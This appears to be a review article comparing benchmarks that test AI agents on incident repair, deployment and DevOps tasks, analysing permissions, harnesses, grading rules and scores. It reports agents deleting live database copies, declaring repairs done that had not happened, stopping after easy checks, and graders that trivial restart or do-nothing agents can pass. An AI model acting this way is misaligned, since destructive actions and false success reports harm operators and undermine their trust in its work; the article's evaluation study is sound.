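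The agent has no general credentials for the cluster. Fu and colleagues define three levels of access:

- Confined access provides a few specific diagnostic and repair functions, with no command line inside the application's pods.
- Shell-visible access adds a restricted command line in selected pods, where most files are read-only.
- Build-capable access lets the agent edit the source code of one service and rebuild it.

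The agent has 60 minutes, including the time its harness takes to start, and may declare at any point that it has finished. A program then checks the repair while traffic continues.

The time limit affects some models much more than others. In 325 of the 3,000 runs, the agent ran out of time or steps before declaring it had finished, and only eight of those runs had repaired the system. Such runs made up 32% of GPT-6 Astra's failures but 5% of Claude Fable 5.1's. Astra still had the highest pass rate, at 59%, so a longer limit might increase its lead. The limit also means that the speed of a commercial service can affect a model's score. Over a third of the failures of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 were of this kind, and Fu and colleagues blame its provider, presumably for slow or limited service. They also acknowledge that the agents had no clock.

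Other benchmarks set different limits. SREGym stops an agent after 30 minutes, and InfraBench typically does the same. The main Cloud-OpsBench experiments allow 20 steps however long they take, which favours a slow model that needs few queries.

### Root access in InfraBench

InfraBench gives the agent root (full administrator) access. The agent can log in to neighbouring machines, restart services and, on physical hardware, switch the power on and off through a separate management controller. Four of the 12 tasks run on physical machines, seven on clusters of virtual machines and one in a container. Gao and colleagues choose the type of machine to suit the fault, because a container has no power supply to control and a single process cannot reproduce a disagreement between copies of a database.

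Incident-Arena's permissions are probably closer to what a cautious company would first allow. But they make the repair easier to find, because it must be among the few actions available. The agent still has to choose well, since some settings it can reach are off limits for the task. An agent with root access has far more places to look and can do far more damage. In InfraBench, some agents deleted live database copies to force a machine back into its cluster. A high score in Incident-Arena is therefore weak evidence that an agent would be safe with root access.

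Neither benchmark reports results for the same task at two levels of access. Fu and colleagues describe varying the agent's permissions, but each task has a fixed level, and the type of fault also changes with the application. Their results therefore cannot show how much an agent would gain from wider permissions.

### A score for the model and the harness

The harness determines how an agent uses its access. Tang and colleagues ran Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from 2025, in four harnesses on the same DevOps-Gym tasks.

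| Harness | Build and configuration | Monitoring | Issue fixing | Test writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 51.85% | 20.56% | 23.87% | 13.87% |
| OpenHands | 42.59% | 14.70% | 23.87% | 11.61% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 29.62% | 2.91% | 5.16% | 0.98% |
| Aider | 5.55% | 0.00% | 9.67% | 2.25% |

On build tasks, the gap between the best and worst harness is 46 percentage points. When Tang and colleagues kept the OpenHands harness and changed the model, the gap across five models was 31 points. The ranking of the harnesses also depends on the type of task. Aider solved far fewer build tasks than mini-SWE-agent but fixed nearly twice as many issues.

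The feedback an agent gets is part of the explanation. Tang and colleagues attribute 33% of the build failures they examined to limits in the agent's tools and environment, which a company could improve without changing the model. For example, an agent might write a malformed configuration file and have no tool to check it. Such errors were more common in OpenHands than in Claude Code.

The effect can be much smaller. Clark and colleagues ran the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both Stratus and Claude Code. Without noise, Claude Code diagnosed more failures (72.6% against 61.5%), while Stratus mitigated slightly more (78.5% against 75.6%). Stratus filters telemetry before the model sees it and can undo a failed repair. Claude Code used 1.81 times as many tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. With noise, Claude Code led by 11 points on diagnosis and 15 on mitigation.

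Wang and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 in several harnesses on Cloud-OpsBench and found similar diagnostic accuracy. The harnesses differed mainly in token use and in how often the agent collected all the evidence for its answer. Accuracy was probably similar because the benchmark gives every agent the same twelve tools, so the harness has less effect on the result than in DevOps-Gym, where it controls how the agent edits files and runs builds.

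A specialised harness can make an agent perform worse. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) reports that a general harness not designed for root-cause analysis outperforms purpose-built agents on OpenRCA and another diagnosis benchmark, RCAEval. Many of the purpose-built agents fix how the investigation will proceed in advance, for example by making the model follow a standard procedure. That may have helped weaker models but can prevent a stronger one from following the evidence.

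Some benchmarks impose part of the harness. Chen and colleagues built AIOpsLab with a central program that coordinates the agent and the test system. Clark and colleagues object that AIOpsLab forces every agent to alternate between reasoning and action in one fixed pattern, so developers must first adapt any agent that works differently. SREGym requires only that the agent submit its answer through a standard function.

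InfraBench makes the opposite comparison, varying the model within a fixed harness. In Claude Code, average scores ranged from 52.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 89.2% with Claude Fable 5. In Google's Gemini CLI, they ranged from 46.1% to 75.5%. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal, even with good tools. But no model appears in more than one harness, so the results cannot show how much the harness contributes. For example, Grok 4.5 scored 84.3% in Cursor's harness and Claude Opus 5 scored 83.1% in Claude Code, but these scores do not establish which model is better at the work.

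Incident-Arena has the same limitation. Nine of its ten models run in their developers' own harnesses, and the tenth, GLM-5.3, runs in Claude Code. This is a sensible way to compare products a company might buy, but a company that plans to run one of these models in its own harness needs to test that combination.

### When a safeguard stops the agent

A model may also refuse the task. Providers train or equip their models to refuse requests that look like cyberattacks, and repairing a server can look like an attack because both may involve probing network ports, inspecting credentials or changing access rights.

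Fu and colleagues occasionally encountered such refusals. They retried the run up to three times, which usually solved the problem, and counted it as a failure if the model still refused. Counting refusals as failures is fair if the score is meant to predict whether an agent will resolve an incident, since a refusal leaves the service broken. But it makes the score a misleading measure of skill, because a provider could change the score by adjusting a safeguard without changing the model's knowledge of Kubernetes.

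A run that succeeds only after two retries still counts as an ordinary pass, even though an engineer on call would have lost time and might have had to restart the agent herself. Fu and colleagues don't classify refusals separately from other failures, so readers cannot tell how much refusals lowered each model's score.

Safeguards also interfered with the analysis. Fu and colleagues used four models to check the records of all 3,000 runs for cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 696 of the records, Claude Opus 5 refused 138, GPT-6 Astra refused 11 and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused none. Only 2,272 runs received a verdict from all four. The refused records plausibly contained more suspicious behaviour than the rest. If so, a comparison limited to those 2,272 runs would understate how often agents tried to cheat.

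## How a diagnosis or a repair is graded

A grader judges whether the patch, written diagnosis or changed system that an agent leaves behind solves the problem. A false pass accepts work that did not solve it, and a false failure rejects work that did. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) say that a benchmark has outcome validity if a positive verdict always goes together with real success. They wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which lists what each type of grader needs, based on their experience of building benchmarks, a survey of best practices, and problems that others had reported. They applied it to ten popular agent benchmarks, from coding to web browsing, and found that seven fell short on outcome validity.

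### Tests that must turn from fail to pass

Coding benchmarks grade a patch by running tests on the patched code. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) describes how SWE-bench takes its tasks from accepted code changes with tests that failed before the developers' patch and passed after it. DevOps-Gym uses the same method for issue fixing. To grade an agent, SWE-bench applies the agent's patch instead of the developers' and reruns the tests. At least one test that failed before must now pass, and tests that passed before must still pass.

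SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers edited for their own fix, so a patch can break a feature tested elsewhere in the project and still pass. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) took 877 passing patches from three coding agents on SWE-bench Verified and ran every test in each project. They found that 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed tests that the developers' own patch passed, which lowered the agents' scores by an average of 4.5 percentage points. The 7.8% is a share of the patches that had passed, not of "all patches", as stated in the abstract.

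Some wrong patches pass even the full set of tests. In one task, the mathematics library SymPy wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation turned off. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. This stopped the false error, but it also let the library accept coordinates that really were imaginary.

To find such cases, Wang, Pradel and Liu had a language model write tests that would pass on either the generated patch or the developers' patch and fail on the other. About 30% of the passing patches behaved differently from the developers' version. Some of these may still be correct, since the issue may not fully specify the expected behaviour. The team inspected 77 of the differing patches and judged 22 certainly wrong and four correct, but could not decide on the other 51. They estimate that 11% of all passing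 patches are wrong.

Tests can also reject good patches, for example by requiring a function name that the issue never mentions. OpenAI created the 500-task SWE-bench Verified by hiring 93 developers to filter out tasks whose tests were too specific or unrelated to the issue. Zhu and colleagues recommend this kind of human review and measuring how much of the code the tests run.

### Matching the name of a cause

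The simplest grader compares a diagnosis with an answer key, because a diagnosis cannot be run like code. Cloud-OpsBench gives the agent a list of components and a list of fault types, and the agent must choose the right entry from each. On Online Boutique, a demonstration shop, GPT-5 chose the right component in 86% of cases but got both the component and the fault type right in only 68%. On Train Ticket, some models identified the fault type more often than the component. Qwen3.5-Plus identified the fault type in 79% of cases and the component in 67%. Wang and colleagues, who built Cloud-OpsBench, explain that a database failure in Train Ticket may appear in the logs of a service that uses the database, so an agent can recognise the fault type but blame the wrong component.

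Fixed lists of answers prevent disputes over wording, but they also let the agent choose from a list, which an engineer on call can't do.

Free text is harder to match. A program that searches for the phrase "wrong port" will accept "the wrong port is not the cause" unless it handles negation, and it will also accept an answer that lists every possible cause. Zhu and colleagues warn about both problems, and about answer keys so simple that an agent can guess them. Incident-Arena does not grade the diagnosis because Fu and colleagues found pattern-based checks too brittle. ITBench compares the answer with an annotated map of how the failure spread between services. Clark and colleagues object that making such maps by hand is error-prone and hard for many problems.

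### SREGym's nine questions

To grade a diagnosis, SREGym gives a language model the known root cause, the agent's diagnosis and nine yes/no questions. For each question, the model returns an answer, supporting evidence and a confidence level.

| Group | Questions about the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Location | 1. Does it name the component where the fault began? |
| | 2. Does it distinguish that component from those that failed as a consequence? |
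| | 3. Does it avoid naming a healthy component as the origin? |
| Nature of the fault | 4. Does it identify the mechanism, such as a wrong port or a missing setting? |
| | 5. Does it include concrete details, such as the incorrect value? |
| | 6. Does it avoid naming an unrelated type of fault? |
| Scope | 7. Does it avoid blaming components that played no part? |
| | 8. Does it include every component that the reference lists as contributing or affected? |
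| | 9. Does it describe the impact correctly? |

Let $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ be the share of "yes" answers in each group. The groups have equal weight, and the diagnosis passes if

$$S = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + s_3}{3} \geq \frac{7}{9}.$$

Suppose an agent correctly reports that the user service has the wrong port and gives the value. It also says that a healthy cache contributed to the failure and leaves out one of the affected services, but describes the impact correctly. Its group scores are 3/3, 3/3 and 1/3, so

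$$S = \frac{1 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}}{3} = \frac{7}{9},$$

and it just passes. If it also gets the impact wrong, the scores are 3/3, 3/3 and 0/3, so $S = 6/9$ and it fails. Since every group has three questions, the rule amounts to at least seven "yes" answers out of nine, and no diagnosis can pass with a zero in any group.

Because the questions overlap, some errors lose more of them than others. An agent that names the wrong service will usually lose the whole first group and question 7, so it fails. One that names the right service and mechanism but no port number loses only question 5. When a problem has two faults, an agent that finds only one might also pass, depending on how strictly the model grades questions 1 to 6.

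To check the verdicts, Clark and colleagues had a domain expert label 100 diagnoses and ran two other models on the same sample. They report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching verdicts and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If two graders each pass half of the answers, they would agree about half the time by chance, so $p_e = 0.5$. If they agree on 95% of answers, kappa is $(0.95 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.90$. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

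| Graders compared | Same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (the default) and the expert | 95% | 0.90 |
| Kimi K2.5 and the expert | 88% | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 and the expert | 85% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 | 97% | 0.94 |

The default model's agreement with the expert is high, though the labels come from one person. The choice of model still matters, since replacing Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.4 would triple the number of disagreements with the expert, from five to 15. Clark and colleagues therefore go too far when they infer from the agreement between GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 that the verdict depends mainly on the checklist, whichever model applies it. Those two models also agree with each other more often than either agrees with the expert, so they probably make some of the same mistakes.

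Five disagreements in 100 matter when scores are close. Without noise, Claude Code diagnosed 72.6% of failures and Codex 70.0%, a gap that grading errors could produce. Sonnet 4.6 also powered two of the four agents it graded, so any bias toward answers like its own would distort the comparison.

### Correct diagnoses without the evidence

An agent can name the right cause after seeing one suggestive error message. To detect this, Wang and colleagues also grade the investigation, using the agent's queries and the responses to them. For each case, they list the facts that connect the symptom to the cause and the queries that would reveal each fact.

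In one case, Online Boutique's currency service receives no traffic. Kubernetes finds the pods for a service by their labels. This service's configuration asks for pods with the label "production", which its pods lack. There are four relevant facts:

- $M_1$: the service has no pods to send traffic to.
- $M_2$: its configuration requires the "production" label.
- $M_3$: the running pods do not have that label.
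- $M_4$: the application's deployment file shows both the requirement and the missing label.

The evidence is complete if the agent has established

$$M_1 \land [M_4 \lor (M_2 \land M_3)].$$

The agent must see that the service has no pods, and then either read the deployment file or compare the configuration with the pods. An agent that finds $M_1$ and $M_2$ but never looks at the pods meets the first requirement and half of the second, so its coverage is $(1 + \tfrac{1}{2})/2 = 0.75$. Its evidence is incomplete even if its diagnosis is right. Extra queries don't reduce coverage.

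GPT-5 gave the right diagnosis in 68% of cases on Online Boutique but collected complete evidence in only 39%. On Train Ticket, the figures were 68% and 40%. In 33.1% of all Online Boutique cases, GPT-5 was right without complete evidence, about half of its correct diagnoses. That share is larger than the roughly 29-point difference between the two Online Boutique figures because some cases with complete evidence ended in a wrong diagnosis. Fu and colleagues quote a wider gap from the same benchmark, 0.76 against 0.38, but none of the eleven models in the main comparison of the benchmark's November 2026 version has that pair of scores.

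Wang and colleagues inspected 100 correct diagnoses with incomplete evidence, drawn from three models, to check whether the annotators had missed valid routes to the answer. Only five diagnoses had used such a route. In 73, the agent had stopped at a telling log message without checking the setting or resource behind it. In the other 22, the evidence still fitted more than one cause.

Experienced engineers also recognise familiar errors without checking every link, so incomplete evidence does not make a diagnosis wrong. But incomplete evidence is a problem if someone has to approve the repair, or if the message has two possible causes that need different repairs. Some models collect complete evidence and still give the wrong diagnosis. Qwen3-14B did this in 21.7% of Online Boutique cases, more than twice as often as it gave the right diagnosis without complete evidence. The evidence score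 is therefore useful alongside accuracy but cannot replace it.

### A cleared alert

The least demanding way to grade a repair is to check whether the alert has cleared. According to Fu and colleagues, this is how ITBench decides that a scenario has been mitigated. The check is easy to automate and resembles what an engineer sees first, but the alert is only a sign of the problem. Restarting the leaking recommendation service, for example, would clear the alert without fixing the leak.

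Clark and colleagues, citing the study that introduced the agent Stratus, report that a generic loop that restarts pods could pass eight of 18 ITBench mitigation problems without fixing the defect. An agent that scored 44% on those problems would therefore have shown no more skill than that loop. Three of SREGym's authors also worked on ITBench, so this criticism comes partly from its own developers.

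The same weakness occurs outside operations. In τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, some requests are impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes. The correct result for these requests is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. They recommend reporting simple baselines next to the agents' scores. For repair tasks, useful baselines would be an agent that does nothing and one that restarts everything.

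An alert can also produce a false failure. If its rule averages errors over ten minutes, it may still be active for several minutes after a correct repair, and a grader that checks it too early will mark the run as failed.

### A healthy system

A stricter grader checks the system itself. According to Fu and colleagues, AIOpsLab passes a mitigation if every service is up afterwards. How much this proves depends on what "up" means. In AIOpsLab's own example of a refused connection on port 9090, the user service's pod was running the whole time, so a check that looked only at pod status in Kubernetes would have passed the broken system.

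Each problem in SREGym has its own program that checks whether the planted fault is gone and the system has recovered. The program measures the share of user requests that succeed and checks the state of the processes and the cluster. The restarted recommendation service would fail if the program checked for the missing clean-up code, even while customers could use the shop normally.

Checking for the original fault can fail a correct repair, because a fault may have several good repairs. If a service listens on the wrong port, an agent can correct the service or change its callers to match. A grader that compares the configuration with a stored answer would reject the second repair, while one that sends real requests would accept it. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist therefore requires the answer key to cover every state that a successful agent could produce. It also requires checks on parts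 of the system that should not change, and a target state complex enough that random changes are unlikely to reach it.

Graders tied to incidental details can also stop working over time. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to public websites had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use. This lowered one agent's score on the 46 tasks by 28 percentage points.

A healthy system is not proof that the agent understood the failure. In SREGym, agents restored the system in 22% to 62% of the runs in which their diagnosis was wrong, compared with 68% to 89% when it was right. For Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 in runs without noise, the figures were 61.5% and 89.2%. It diagnosed 61.5% of failures correctly, so the share of all runs with a wrong diagnosis and a successful mitigation was

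$$(1 - 0.615) \times 0.615 \approx 0.24.$$

About 30% of one agent's successful mitigations followed a diagnosis that was graded wrong. Clark and colleagues found two reasons for such cases. Some agents matched a familiar symptom to an action that happened to work, and others found the cause only after a first repair had failed. SREGym grades the diagnosis that the agent submits before starting the repair, so later corrections earn no credit. The diagnosis score can therefore understate what the agent knew at the end, and the mitigation score alone can overstate it. SREGym also reports the share of runs in which both the diagnosis and the mitigation were right, which was 54.8% for that agent.

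### Health that survives load and restart

The state checks in the 2025 checklist cover what to compare, but none requires checking again later. Two 2026 benchmarks, InfraBench and Incident-Arena, check a repair again after a wait or a restart. Fu and colleagues, who created Incident-Arena, compared thirteen benchmarks and found that only these two do so explicitly. They don't count SREGym because it states no fixed waiting period, even though its self-sustaining overloads require continued monitoring.

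Incident-Arena has two sets of checks, which it calls gates. The outcome gate measures the service for 180 seconds after the agent has stopped, while simulated users continue to send requests. It compares the share of useful work completed, the response time and the error rate with limits based on the healthy application. The measurement begins at the start of a complete traffic cycle, so an agent cannot benefit from finishing when traffic is low.

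The safety gate tests whether the repair lasts and whether it caused damage. The grader restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, then checks that the corrected setting is still in place. It also checks that the agent changed only what the task allowed and left protected data and safeguards intact, so a repair that deletes a queue of waiting jobs or turns off user traffic fails. The grader decides the verdict without using a language model, passing a run only if it clears both gates and counting missing evidence as a failure.

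Of the 3,000 runs, 1,139 passed both gates, 625 failed both and 1,236 passed only one. The paper is unclear about which gate those 1,236 runs failed. Its table appears to show that 990 failed only the safety gate and 246 failed only the outcome gate, but its text describes 340 runs that failed only the outcome gate. A grader that used only one gate would have passed at least 246 more runs, whichever gate it used.

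Fu and colleagues also tested whether an agent could pass by reporting a repair that had not happened. They changed one task so that an outside process restored a database fault about once a second, which made a lasting repair impossible. The agent reported the fault as resolved in 11 of 17 runs, and the outcome checks rejected all 11. The agent had based each of these reports on a test write to the database that succeeded in the brief interval before the fault returned. This is good evidence for checking repairs over a longer period, although it comes from one task and one agent.

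Strict gates can also reject useful work. A correct repair may fail if a backlog takes longer than the grading period to clear. An agent may also restore the service by changing a setting that the task does not permit it to change. That should count as a failure if the restriction protects something, but this is less clear if the task author didn't think of that repair. Still, 73 runs passed without carrying out every action in the reference solution. In some of these, the agent may have found another good repair, while others may be false passes.

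### Durability and clean-up in InfraBench

InfraBench can check a task at four points: immediately after the agent finishes, during continued use, after a restart, and when someone removes the resources or closes the incident. Not every task has all four. Gao and colleagues sort the individual checks into three types.

| Type of check | Passed | Total | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function: does the service work, with its data consistent? | 1,276 | 1,395 | 91.5% |
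| Durability: does the repair survive a restart? | 131 | 162 | 80.9% |
| Clean-up: has the agent removed leftovers and old settings? | 189 | 486 | 38.9% |

The three rates come from different sets of tasks, so they do not show the same repairs gradually failing. The clean-up rate comes from only two tasks. Agents passed 188 of 432 clean-up checks in a task that involved correcting a job scheduler's settings, and one of 54 in a task based on a real incident at a university computing centre. Weighting the two tasks equally would give a clean-up rate of about 23%.

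In the university incident, a rebuilt server's new identity did not match the central registry, so users could not retrieve data. The agent has to restore trust between the server and the registry, get the dependent services working and remove a marker showing that the incident is open. The better runs did everything except remove the marker. Gao and colleagues count these runs as unfinished because, by the operators' standards, the incident is still open. The requirement is reasonable if the agent could have known about it. When almost every agent fails the same simple step, the benchmark's author should check the instructions as well as the agents, and the Agentic Benchmark Checklist recommends inspecting such outliers. One run with Grok 4.5 did close the incident, so the step was at least possible.

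Incident-Arena would fail a run for one missed requirement, whereas InfraBench gives partial credit on ten of its 12 tasks. If a fraction $p_c$ of all recorded runs passes check $c$, that check has the weight

$$w_c = (1 - p_c) + 0.1.$$

The score is the total weight of the passed checks divided by the total weight of all checks. A check that every run passes has a weight of 0.1, and one that no run passes has a weight of 1.1. In an example from Gao and colleagues, an agent that passes seven of eight checks but fails the hardest scores about 0.53, while equal weights would give it 0.875.

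Giving more weight to checks that few agents pass separates strong agents from weak ones, but it ignores how much each check matters. If nearly every agent preserves the customers' data, the check for lost data will have little weight, and an agent that destroys the data may lose fewer points than one that forgets to close a ticket. A company choosing an agent would need to set its own weights, or fail any run that misses an essential check such as data preservation.

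## Failures in building, deploying, monitoring and patching

The best set-up tested on DevOps-Gym, Claude Code with Claude 4 Sonnet, scored 51.85% on building, 20.56% on monitoring, 23.87% on issue fixing and 13.87% on test writing. Tang and colleagues tested only models from 2025, and no DevOps-Gym scores for current models appear to be public. Newer benchmarks with similar tasks give some idea of how agents have changed since then, and several also cover deployment, which DevOps-Gym leaves out.

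### Broken builds and new builds

The build score combines repairs of broken builds with implementation tasks, which require something new. Tang and colleagues break down 18 of the 20 implementation tasks by type. Claude Code completed six of those 18: two of eight moves to a new build tool, one of five releases, one of two plugins and two of three version upgrades. It solved 28 of all 54 build tasks, so it must have repaired between 20 and 22 of the 34 broken builds, or roughly 60%. Repairs are probably easier because most of the configuration is already right and an error message points to the rest.

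Tang and colleagues attribute 37% of build failures to gaps in specialised knowledge, 33% to the agent's tools and environment, and 23% to poor planning over several steps. They leave the other 7% unexplained. Unused imports are a common example of the tool problem. Go does not compile a file that imports a library without using it, and the agent had no checker to detect such imports. In many planning failures, the agent fixed one error and then lost track of the others. The team partly blames its own prompts, many of which did not tell the agent to rerun the build after each fix.

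Their example of missing knowledge is less clear-cut. The agent had to configure GoReleaser, a tool that packages Go programs, for the web server Caddy. Its configuration was valid but lacked three build tags, compiler options whose names suggest that they leave out support for certain databases. The task instructions included "Configure build tags" but didn't name any, and the success criteria didn't mention them. A Caddy developer might know which tags to use, but the failure also reflects an unstated requirement. In the OpenHands harness, all five models failed all five release tasks, which could mean that the work is hard or that other requirements are also unstated.

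### From a build to a running service

A program that builds may still fail to start, or start and then fail to reach its database. *FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tests deployment with 136 tasks. The agent receives an application and writes the configuration that packages it, connects its services and monitors their health. In 66 tasks it starts from scratch, and in 70 it repairs a configuration that the researchers deliberately broke.

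The grader copies only the agent's configuration files into a fresh environment and deploys the application again, so a container that the agent started by hand earns nothing. It then checks four things:

- Build: the container images build.
- Readiness: the services start and stay up.
- Behaviour: the application answers requests correctly, and its alerts fire during an injected fault but not otherwise.
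- Conformance: the deployment follows the remaining rules, such as the number of copies of a service and a ban on plain-text passwords.

If $b$, $r$, $e$ and $c$ are 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure in these checks, the score is

$$s = 0.25\,(b + br + bre + brc).$$

A service that builds but never becomes ready therefore scores 0.25, no matter how good the rest of its configuration is. The agent solves the task only if all four checks pass.

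Seven models from 2026 each attempted every task once in the same simple harness. They solved between 52.9% (Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) and 75.0% (Gemini 3.6 Flash) of the tasks. The middle column below gives Ding and colleagues' failure counts, and the other figures are calculated from those counts.

| Check | Runs that got this far | Failed here | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 952 | 52 | 5.5% |
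| Readiness | 900 | 110 | 12.2% |
| Behaviour | 790 | 97 | 12.3% |
| Conformance | 693 | 54 | 7.8% |

The team had predicted that the most common failure would be a deployment that builds but does not run, and the counts support this. But failures in which the services ran but did not work correctly were about as common, so a check that only waits for every service to become ready would miss almost half of the failures.

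On average, the models solved 82.0% of the repair tasks but only 51.3% of the tasks that started from scratch. The two groups contain different tasks, so the starting point may not explain the whole gap, but the gap matches the pattern in DevOps-Gym's builds. All ten tasks that no model solved required a new configuration.

Limits on steps or time ended 103 of the 313 failed runs. Ding and colleagues also asked a junior engineer to direct Claude Sonnet 5 through Claude Code on 25 tasks. The engineer solved 23, while the model alone had solved 18 in the simple harness. The difference may be due to the engineer's judgement, the better harness or, with only 25 tasks, chance.

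*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) starts the agent on a bare virtual machine. The agent has to install the software that accompanies a research paper, without ready-made containers, so that one of the paper's experiments runs. Five models in OpenHands passed between 7.8% and 51.0% of the 51 tasks. In 102 of the 181 failed runs, the agent decided that it had finished, often after checking something easier than the task required.

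One DeployBench task involves AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models to new tasks. An agent could stop after confirming that the AdaLoRA library loads, but that check would not reveal a failure in the method's central step. The grader runs a short training session on 64 examples and looks for a file that this step produces.

A harness can make the agent check its work against a real build. *EnvAgent* (2026) describes a harness that plans a project's dependencies, writes a container configuration and repairs it using the errors from each attempt. It produced working environments for an average of 43.5 of 54 projects, compared with 23.5 for Codex and Claude Code. The same team built the harness and the benchmark, so a test on another team's tasks would be more convincing.

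### Pipelines and infrastructure code

A continuous integration (CI) server needs a configuration file that lists the steps to run on each change. *Can LLMs Write CI?* (2025) tested six models on writing these files for GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, from plain-language descriptions. GPT-4o left out or renamed steps, misread descriptions and added unrequested steps. A renamed step may be harmless, but a missing one can let untested code through.

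*CI-Repair-Bench* (2026) grades repairs by rerunning the project's complete pipeline, including stages other than tests. The models did well on local failures that a tool had flagged. They did much worse when the cause was in the environment or a dependency, where the error message may be far from the setting that needs to change.

Many companies also describe their servers, networks and databases in files, from which a tool creates them, a practice known as infrastructure as code. Terraform is a widely used tool for this. Its "plan" command previews the changes without making them, so researchers can use it as an easy check. But *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) found that only 59% of the reference solutions in an earlier benchmark, IaC-Eval, completed the plan step. If a benchmark requires a valid plan, a model could reproduce many of these solutions exactly and still fail, which makes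 models look worse than they are until the reference solutions are repaired.

Even when a plan is valid, the cloud provider may reject the result, or the result may not be what the user wanted. The benchmark in *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) therefore checks whether the code deploys, matches the user's intent and is secure, as well as whether its syntax is correct. Its 153 tasks cover 58 Amazon cloud services. *SWE-InfraBench* (2026) uses Amazon's CDK, which lets developers describe infrastructure in an ordinary programming language. It also tests agents that receive error messages and test results between attempts, which is closer to how an engineer would work.

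### Connecting services in APEX-SWE

*APEX-SWE* (Kottamasu, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can make several services work together. In each of 100 integration tasks, the agent writes and deploys code that connects applications such as an online shop, a customer database and a simulation of Amazon's cloud. Programs then query the services to check the result. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.5, passed 50.7% of runs.

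Insufficient checking caused 52% of the failures. For example, GPT-5.2 Codex wrote a script that found products with low stock and emailed a warning. The script reported three products when there were six, but the agent never compared its output with the shop's data. Another 22% came from misunderstanding the environment. GPT-5.1 Codex, for example, ignored tools that would have logged it in automatically and spent over 60% of its steps on access errors. Its final report listed no completed issues because its script could not read them. The rest came from missed requirements (14%) and faulty execution (12%), mostly malformed tool calls.

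Kottamasu and colleagues conclude that success depends more on separating assumptions from verified facts than on coding ability. They note that in 95% of successful integration runs, the agent first queried the services to learn what they could do. Without the same figure for failed runs, this does not show that querying first led to the success.

The paper also reports that models passed 39.5% of runs on tasks with one service but 18.6% on tasks with two or more. Those figures imply an overall average of about 30%, but the paper's integration scores average 37%. The two pass rates may come from an earlier set of runs, so the size of the gap between them is uncertain.

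Scores have risen quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest combined score in the paper, 40.5% across the integration tasks and another 100 tasks on finding and fixing bugs from logs. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 67.6% on Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, the current leaderboard from the company that developed the test. A somewhat older leaderboard, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for SWEs*, lists separate scores for the two sets of tasks. The best integration score rose from 50.7% in the paper to 68.1%, and the best score on the log-based tasks doubled from 31.7% to 63.5%. Part of the rise might come from a change in grading, because the paper ranks models by tests alone, while a language model grades the work against a list of criteria according to the leaderboard's explanation.

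### Watching a system that slowly degrades

Tang and colleagues found four types of error in DevOps-Gym's monitoring tasks.

| Error | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One-off commands | 37% | Running "top", which lists processes and their memory use, once, although a leak appears only as growth over time |
| Early conclusions | 26% | Submitting an answer without monitoring the program |
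| Misreading the data | 26% | Recording three logs but answering from one |
| Coarse sampling | 11% | Checking every 10 to 60 seconds and missing a brief spike in processor use |

These shares match 10, 7, 7 and 3 out of 27 failures, the number Claude Code would have had on 34 tasks. They may therefore describe only Claude Code, with each error type based on 10 or fewer runs.

In the misreading example, the agent collected the right evidence and still failed. It recorded processor use, memory use and open files in separate logs, then read the whole processor log, which filled its context. The harness replaced the conversation with a summary that described the processor activity as abnormal, so the agent reported a processor problem without opening the other logs.

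The low monitoring scores may improve without any increase in context length, because part of the skill is choosing a method that doesn't require reading every observation. For example, an agent could write a short script that records memory every second and prints only the change over five minutes. Tang and colleagues argue that monitoring is hard for language models because a constant stream of observations exhausts their context, and a script like this would reduce how much the model has to read.

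A similar problem appears in APEX-SWE's log-based tasks. On one task, Claude Opus 4.5 narrowed its search results from 15,729 characters to 2,354 and then to 264, which contained the error. On the same task, DeepSeek V3.2 ran one broad search, ignored a warning that the output was incomplete and started changing code. Poor handling of logs and other context accounted for 38% of failures in this half of the benchmark.

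These logs are fixed text, though, with 10 to 20 lines of symptoms among 500 to 1,000 lines of normal activity. The recent gains on APEX-SWE therefore show progress in searching logs and fixing code, but provide little evidence about how well agents monitor a live program.

### What guessing would earn

DevOps-Gym's monitoring prompt defines five types of anomaly, and the agent must write one label to a file. Tang and colleagues don't report a score for guessing. The calculation below is based on their description of the task and is not one of their results.

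An agent that picks one of $k$ labels at random has a $1/k$ chance of being right on each task, however often each label is the correct answer. With five labels, its expected score is 20%, or 6.8 of 34 tasks. Claude Code's 20.56% corresponds to seven. The chance that a guesser gets at least seven right is

$$P(X \geq 7) = \sum_{i=7}^{34} \binom{34}{i}\, 0.2^{i}\, 0.8^{34-i} \approx 0.53.$$

The number of labels is uncertain because the paper elsewhere lists six types of anomaly plus healthy systems. With seven labels, guessing would average 14.3% and would still match Claude Code's score about a fifth of the time, so the score is not clearly better than chance under either count.

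An agent that gave the same answer every time could equal or beat Claude Code if it happened to choose the label that is correct most often. If five labels cover all 34 tasks, at least one label must be correct for seven or more of them, because six tasks per label would account for only 30.

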